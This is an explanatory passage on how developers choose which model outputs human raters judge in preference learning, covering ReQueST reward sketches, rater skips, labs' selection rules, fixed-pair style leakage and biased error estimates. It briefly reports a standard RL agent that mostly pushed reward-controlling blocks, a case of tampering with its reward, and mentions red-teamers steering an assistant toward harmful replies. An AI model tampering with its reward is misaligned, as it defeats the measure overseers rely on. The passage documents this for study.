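### Clips from a learned simulator

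*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent sees a 3D arena in the first person and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In another, two red blocks control the reward signal, and touching them counts as tampering.

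Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring these arenas while trying to stay safe. Their play produced about 10 million frames, which were used to train the simulator. The raters then watched 50-frame clips that the simulator had generated and drew a curve with the mouse to rate how well things were going at each moment, from −1 to 1. Rahtz and colleagues call these curves reward sketches.

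| Round | Clips | How the simulator chose the actions | Raters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | At random | One contractor | 8 hours |
| Second | 200 | Half to maximise predicted reward, half to minimise it | One contractor | 2 hours |

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned in the arena from the true rewards, ate all three, but even in its best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times during training. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the arena, and all of them happened while contractors were exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues threw out every recording that contained unsafe behaviour and repeated the process with new sketches, the agent was about as safe as before. In the version with blocks, the standard agent mostly pushed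 the blocks around and barely did the task.

These results show that people can judge synthesised behaviour well enough to train an agent, but not that optimising the clips helped. The paper compares the full system with four alternatives: a version trained only on safe recordings, a version with simpler labels, the standard agent and the random one. None of them replaces the 200 optimised clips with random ones. In another test, reward models were trained on different fractions of the sketches, and the agent stopped improving at around 250 of the 700. This doesn't establish that the optimised clips were unnecessary, because each fraction came from both rounds and a set of 250 would have contained about 70 of them.

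The reported hours give no sign that the optimised clips were harder to judge. The first round produced about 20,000 reward values in 8 hours and the second about 5,000 in 2 hours, which is about 1.4 seconds per value in both rounds. This is weak evidence, because the figures are rounded and each round had only one contractor. With one rater per round, it is also unknown how consistent the sketches would have been across people.

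The people in this experiment had a relatively easy job. The optimiser could change only the agent's actions, so the clips stayed roughly feasible. Rahtz and colleagues also trained the simulator to predict many steps ahead, because raters can't use a clip that becomes incoherent halfway through. They used only the two acquisition functions that maximise or minimise predicted reward. The original ReQueST also searched for disagreement and novelty, but the contractors saw no clips chosen for either. Novelty seems the most likely to produce frames that confuse people.

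The contractors were also told to draw a positive, rising curve as the agent approached the nearest visible apple, a falling one as it moved away, and a negative one near the edge or a block. This is closer to estimating distance by eye than to forming a preference. An agent trained only on these sketches would do best to stand beside an apple forever, so Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

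The label format made a large difference. When raters marked moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, as in the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had only about ten examples of "good" moments. A sketch, by contrast, provides information on every frame in which an apple is visible. An optimiser could in principle have synthesised more clips of apples being eaten, but it relies on the reward model for guidance, and the one trained on so few examples was too poor to provide it.

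Rahtz and colleagues describe the contractors' tasks as extremely monotonous, and in one round of feedback the delay in the interface gave people mild motion sickness. The researchers recommend frequent breaks and spreading the work over more people.

### Telling the faults apart

If developers see only that raters disagree, they can't tell whether a query was unintelligible or its options were too close to call. The studies with people recorded these problems differently. Bıyık and colleagues asked participants whether they could tell the options apart, which identifies pairs with no visible difference. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave raters a skip button. Lang and Baum's interface recorded only where people clicked.

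A short list of reasons would separate most of the cases. The headphone shop might offer its raters these:

| What the rater reports | What the reward model can learn | What the shop can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are about equally good | Their rewards are close | Keep the label and query different pairs |
| I can't see any difference | Very little, since a small visible difference may have large effects | Compare answers that are further apart |
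| I can't follow one answer, but the other is clearly better | The clear answer has the higher reward | Keep it as an ordinary label |
| I can't follow either answer | Nothing about their rewards | Leave the pair out |
| I follow both, but I don't know which is correct | Nothing about their rewards | Send the pair to the audio engineer |

Each extra option takes time to read and makes it easier for a tired rater to avoid a hard choice. But the shop shouldn't treat all five answers as "no preference", because the two reset sequences belong in the last row, not the first.

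### Letting raters decline

Kazantzidis and colleagues' raters skipped 29% of pairs. At that rate, the shop needs about 1,400 pairs to collect 1,000 labels. Showing raters the extra 400 pairs is still better than training on 400 guesses, especially if the formula treats some of those guesses as nearly certain evidence.

A skip button can also trap the program in a loop. If the shop leaves skipped pairs out of the training data, the reward models don't change, so their predictions still differ on the same kind of answer. The acquisition function then picks another pair like the one the rater just skipped. To prevent this, the shop could train a small model to predict skipping and multiply each pair's score by the chance that the rater will answer. A pair with a score of 1 and a 30% chance would then count for 0.3 and rank below a pair with a score of 0.5 and a 95% chance, which would count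 for 0.475.

Angluin and colleagues mention a theoretical version of this idea that Frazier and others proposed in 1994. In that version, the program has to learn which items the rater can't classify, as a third category alongside "yes" and "no", and can't label them arbitrarily. For the shop, such a category would show which customer questions need an expert rater. The adjustment shouldn't rule out difficult pairs altogether, though, since some raters need to see several unfamiliar cases before they settle on a rule.

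The main weakness of a skip button is that raters have to know when they can't judge. They know this when they look at a blur, but they probably don't when they read a fluent, false explanation of the warranty, and they will choose that explanation without hesitation.

### Asking more people

Repeated labels help when raters are right more than half the time and make mistakes independently. The table shows how often the majority is right for four kinds of comparison, using invented but plausible figures for a single rater's accuracy.

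| Comparison | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, obvious difference | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Slight difference | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| Two reset sequences, with raters guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two reset sequences, where the destructive one sounds more professional | 30% | 16% | 5% |

For the pair with a slight difference, collecting fifteen times as many labels raises accuracy by 19 points, but it hardly matters which output raters choose. For the reset sequences, more votes either have no effect or make the wrong answer look more certain. Repeating the label is worth the money mainly for pairs with a clear difference that raters sometimes miss through carelessness, and an acquisition function based on uncertainty won't select many of those.

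A few repeated labels are still useful for diagnosis. If five raters split three to two, the shop knows that something is wrong with the pair, but not what. It could then send a sample of the split pairs to the audio engineer. If she finds most of them easy, the ordinary raters lacked knowledge, and the shop needs better raters for those questions. If she can't choose either, the answers are probably about equally good, and the shop can stop paying for labels on them.

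Repetition might also have helped a little in the digit experiment, since averaging four independent clicks would halve the random error in each boundary point. But averaging wouldn't remove consistent differences between people in where they think a 5 ends, and the shop's raters may likewise disagree consistently about how long an answer should be.

### Making queries more realistic, or the question easier

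Requiring synthesised queries to be realistic helps with the problem of strange queries. Students understood 95% of the sentences that Zarecki and Markovitch's program had edited from real ones, and Rahtz and colleagues' contractor could judge clips whose frames were all generated by a simulator. Neither study tested looser requirements with people, so the best setting for human raters is unknown.

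Making queries realistic helps much less when the options are too similar. The robot movements that people couldn't tell apart were all feasible. A developer who worries only about synthesised items looking odd could switch to pool-based selection, send raters only near-ties and conclude that people are unreliable. Selecting queries by information gain is a better way to deal with near-ties.

Neither remedy works when the rater lacks the knowledge to choose. The most promising results in that case come from changing the rater's task. Highlighting words helped Bary's classifier more than labels alone, and sketching a curve helped the apple-eating agent more than choosing among three categories. Both tasks let people report something they could see directly. The headphone shop could do the same by trying each reset sequence on a spare pair of headphones and showing the rater the results, since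 any rater can choose working headphones over broken ones.

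## How developers choose outputs for their raters

Developers who publish their methods mostly describe simple rules for choosing what raters see. A common rule is to take one answer from each of two models and ask raters which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) covers an early version of Anthropic's assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cover Meta's chat models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) documents an open dataset of human comparisons.

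| System or dataset | Source of the answers | Answers shown at once | Raters | Repeated as the model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly models trained on demonstrations, some trained by reinforcement learning | 4 to 9 | About 40 contractors | To a small extent |
| Anthropic's assistant | One model or two different ones | 2 | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| Llama 2 | The current chat models | 2 | Annotators, number not published | 14 weekly batches |
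| Llama 3 | Two different models | 2 | Annotators, who could also edit the better answer | Six rounds |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two different models | 2 | 3 to 5 for each pair | No, the answers already existed |

### Ranking, pairing and repeating

OpenAI's contractors ranked all the answers to each prompt, which gave many comparisons from one reading. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These overlap heavily, since when a prompt has nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

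Developers seem to choose prompts more carefully than answers. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers, removed those that shared a long opening and accepted at most 200 from any one user. It also told contractors to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. HelpSteer3 sampled prompts separately from different languages, topics and levels of complexity. Meta made its prompts harder as Llama 3 improved and concentrated on areas where the model was weak. This is a kind of active selection, though people seem to have directed it.

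*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a loop in which the developer draws a random prompt, samples one answer from each of two current policies, collects a label, retrains, and repeats with the new policies. It credits Anthropic and Meta with showing that this improves models considerably, although experiments on labelling a model's own latest responses have had mixed results. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on every label collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO.

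Repeated collection also changes how hard the queries are. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2, and the share that annotators marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch. Meta attributes this to its models improving, so that annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. That is plausible, but Meta also added annotators and lengthened the conversations over the same period. Sending some early pairs to later annotators would have shown how much of the change came from the answers.

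Meta's process for Llama 3 may have reduced this problem. The two models that produced a pair of answers could differ in their training data and in their strengths, such as code. Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred to improve it, and the edited answer ranked above both originals. The edited answer is a synthesised item, but the person who ranks it also wrote it, so it should make sense to them.

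These reports show what is practical at scale, but not whether another selection rule would have worked better, because a developer normally collects one set of labels and trains one model on it. To test this, Meta would have had to collect a second set of comparisons, chosen by a different rule, and train a second model on them. Some reports also give little detail. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found nothing on how many annotators worked on Llama 2 or who they were. For Llama 4, it found only a statement that classifiers help Meta to "select high-quality prompts and responses", which could mean anything from deleting garbled text to full active learning.

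### A strong model against a weak one

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares several selection rules, though without human raters. The institute's earlier models used the UltraFeedback procedure. As Melikidze and colleagues describe it, the developer draws four responses at random from a pool and a language model scores each one. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, becomes the rejected one.

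The headphone shop's four answers had estimated rewards of 3.0, 2.6, 1.0 and −1.0. Under this procedure, the warranty answer is always the preferred one, and the average gap to the rejected answer is 2.1. The Olmo researchers updated the procedure with newer models and a better judge, but the results didn't improve. They suspect that nearly all the newer models wrote good responses, so the two responses in each pair differed little in quality. They then included weak models in every pool and always rejected the worst response, which in the shop's case would raise the gap to 4.

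They also used the fixed pairing that Melikidze and colleagues tested, in which Qwen3 32B writes every preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B writes every rejected one. Geng and colleagues proposed this kind of pairing in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). The developer decides which model's response will be labelled as preferred before either model writes, so the label is wrong if the small model gives the better answer.

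Fixed pairing suited Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, because there were few open reasoning models to build a pool from. Training it to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but the same responses became useful once the researchers paired them with much weaker ones.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, the researchers tested each source of pairs on a 7-billion-parameter development model:

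| Preference data | Average of nine tests | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 83.2 |
| Data from the previous Olmo | 55.5 | 84.5 |
| UltraFeedback procedure with newer models | 55.4 | 80.8 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| The same, also rejecting the worst response | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| Fixed pairs only | 57.6 | 78.6 |
| Fixed pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 | 83.0 |

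The researchers conclude that the two kinds of pairs complement each other, but most of the gain from combining them comes from one reasoning test, where the score rose from 49.5 with fixed pairs to 66.9 with both. Without that test, the gain over fixed pairs alone falls from 2.8 points to 1.0.

Training on fixed pairs also lowered the development model's instruction-following score by 4.6 points. It lowered the scores of the two sizes of Olmo 3 Think by 2.0 and 3.3 points on the same test.

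Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer a possible explanation. Two models differ in style as well as quality, and with a fixed pair the style gives away the label. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in a share p of its answers and the weak model in a share q. A program that always prefers the answer with bullet points, and tosses a coin if both or neither have them, agrees with the labels at a rate of

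½ + ½ × |p − q|

assuming that p is at least q. If p is 80% and q is 30%, the program gets 75% of the labels right without reading the answers. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because every pair contains the same clue. A large pool with a judge weakens the clue, since the model that likes bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses. It doesn't remove it if better models generally use more bullet points, or if the judge likes them.

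The clues were strong in practice. With Qwen3 4B and 0.6B as the fixed pair, the preferred response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and a judge. The Olmo researchers noticed the same tendency and dropped pairs from their chat data when the responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Formatting was also a clue. On school maths problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting alone, such as bold text and hash signs. Given a randomly chosen preferred response and a randomly chosen rejected one, it ranked them correctly 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

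They then trained a small Olmo model on each kind of data. The judged dataset raised the model's average score by 4.8 points, while fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for three of the four models they tried, with the largest gains on instruction following. They didn't remove the stylistic clues and retrain, so they have only indirect evidence that style caused the poor results.

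These results seem to contradict *Olmo 3*, where fixed pairs beat the older judged data by 2.1 points. The tests may explain part of the disagreement. Over half of that advantage came from a general chat test that Curci and colleagues didn't use, and fixed pairs also did best on chat in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments. Curci and colleagues also trained mostly older and weaker models. Fixed pairs look like an easy way to supplement judged pairs, but replacing judged pairs with them looks risky if the model has to follow precise instructions.

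### People who help to build the query

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the fault. Anthropic's red-teamers wrote to the assistant, saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. The replies were ordinary samples, but the red-teamers' prompts and choices steered the conversation towards failure. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of the two will be harmful 19% of the time, and the red-teamer's next message can build on it.

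This is a practical form of the search that Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed. It also avoids much of the problem of unreadable queries, because the rater wrote the prompt and presumably understands it. Anthropic assessed its crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on how often they agreed with one another. That encourages crowdworkers to try new attacks, but it doesn't check whether they chose well between replies.

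In a public arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models chosen by the site answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings, often on the Elo scale from chess, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula with different units. For example, Geng and colleagues quote Chatbot Arena ratings of 1176 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1103 for a 3-billion one. A gap of 73 points means visitors should prefer the larger model about 60% of the time.

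The simplest pairing rule draws two models at random. A more efficient rule favours the pair whose win rate would become most certain with one more vote. Suppose raters have compared two established models 400 times and a new model with one of them 25 times, and each model wins about half the time. The standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points for the established pair and 10 for the pair with the new model. One more vote would reduce the error about 60 times as much for the new model's pair, so the site should show the new model often until its rating stabilises.

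Under either rule, the site picks the models before they answer, so it can't avoid pairs of nearly identical answers. It is also limited to the prompts its users type. A new model's raw share of wins depends on which opponents the site gave it, so the ratings have to account for the opponents.

### Estimating how often the chatbot fails

When developers choose informative outputs to label, the labelled set doesn't reliably show how often failures occur. Suppose the shop's chatbot sends 10,000 answers in a month, and 200 of them (2%) misstate the warranty. An acquisition function flags 1,000 answers as uncertain, including 120 of the wrong ones. The shop labels a random 500 of the flagged answers and finds about 60 errors. A manager who sees only the labels would conclude that the chatbot is wrong 12% of the time, six times the true rate.

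The estimate can also be too low. If the reward models give fluent false statements high scores with high confidence, the flagged answers might include only five of the 200. The error rate estimated from the labelled set would then be 0.5%.

Trends in the share of errors among labelled answers can also mislead. Suppose that a month later the chatbot makes only 150 errors in 10,000 answers, but an improved acquisition function flags 135 of them. That share rises from 12% to 13.5%, while the true error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%.

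The shop should therefore also label a random sample of ordinary answers and keep it out of training. In the first month, 500 random answers would contain about ten errors, which puts the true rate between 1% and 4%. This estimate is imprecise, but it isn't biased towards the kinds of answer the acquisition function selects. It should also keep each customer's messages entirely in either the training data or the test data. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT's users, so that its test prompts came from people whose prompts it hadn't trained on.

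Selection can also reduce the number of labels needed for evaluation. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) studies how to order comparisons when people judge which of two models is better. It looks for measures of how much two answers differ, so that people first see the pairs least likely to end in a tie. This is a sensible way to find the better model with few labels, but a developer that stopped after those early pairs would underestimate how often the two models tie.

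### Records that allow a correction

The shop can correct for selection afterwards if it knows how likely it was to pick each answer. Suppose it labels one in two of the 1,000 flagged answers and one in 20 of the other 9,000. It finds about 60 errors among the 500 flagged answers it labels and about four among the 450 others. The raw rate is 64 out of 950, or 6.7%. To correct it, the shop counts each flagged error twice and each of the others 20 times:

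60 × 2 + 4 × 20 = 200

That is the true number of errors. If the shop hasn't recorded which answers were flagged, it is left with 6.7%. The correction also fails if the shop always labels only the 500 highest-scoring answers, because the rest then have no chance of selection and no weighting can recover what they contain.

A developer also needs to know what each rater was told to do. Anthropic's red-teamers chose the more harmful reply, so a developer who merged their choices with ordinary preferences would reward harmful replies. OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A later researcher who didn't have the instructions might mistake the resulting difference in labels for a change in the raters' opinions.

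Who labels the outputs, and when, also matters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work for long periods under distressing conditions may start to prefer different answers. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. If they are right, collecting more labels wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two answers 50% of the time normally and 70% of the time when distressed, and half the labels come from distressed raters. However many labels the developer collects, about 60% will favour the warmer answer, and the reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher.

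To detect such a shift, the shop would need to compare each rater's choices over time and know what else they had been working on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and that detailed records of who was assigned which tasks are often missing.

With each label, the shop could store the model version behind each answer, the chance of selection, the instructions, a code for the rater and the time. It has to record these details when it sends the query, because the next round of training changes the reward model, and the shop can't recalculate the old selection scores unless it kept a copy of the earlier model.
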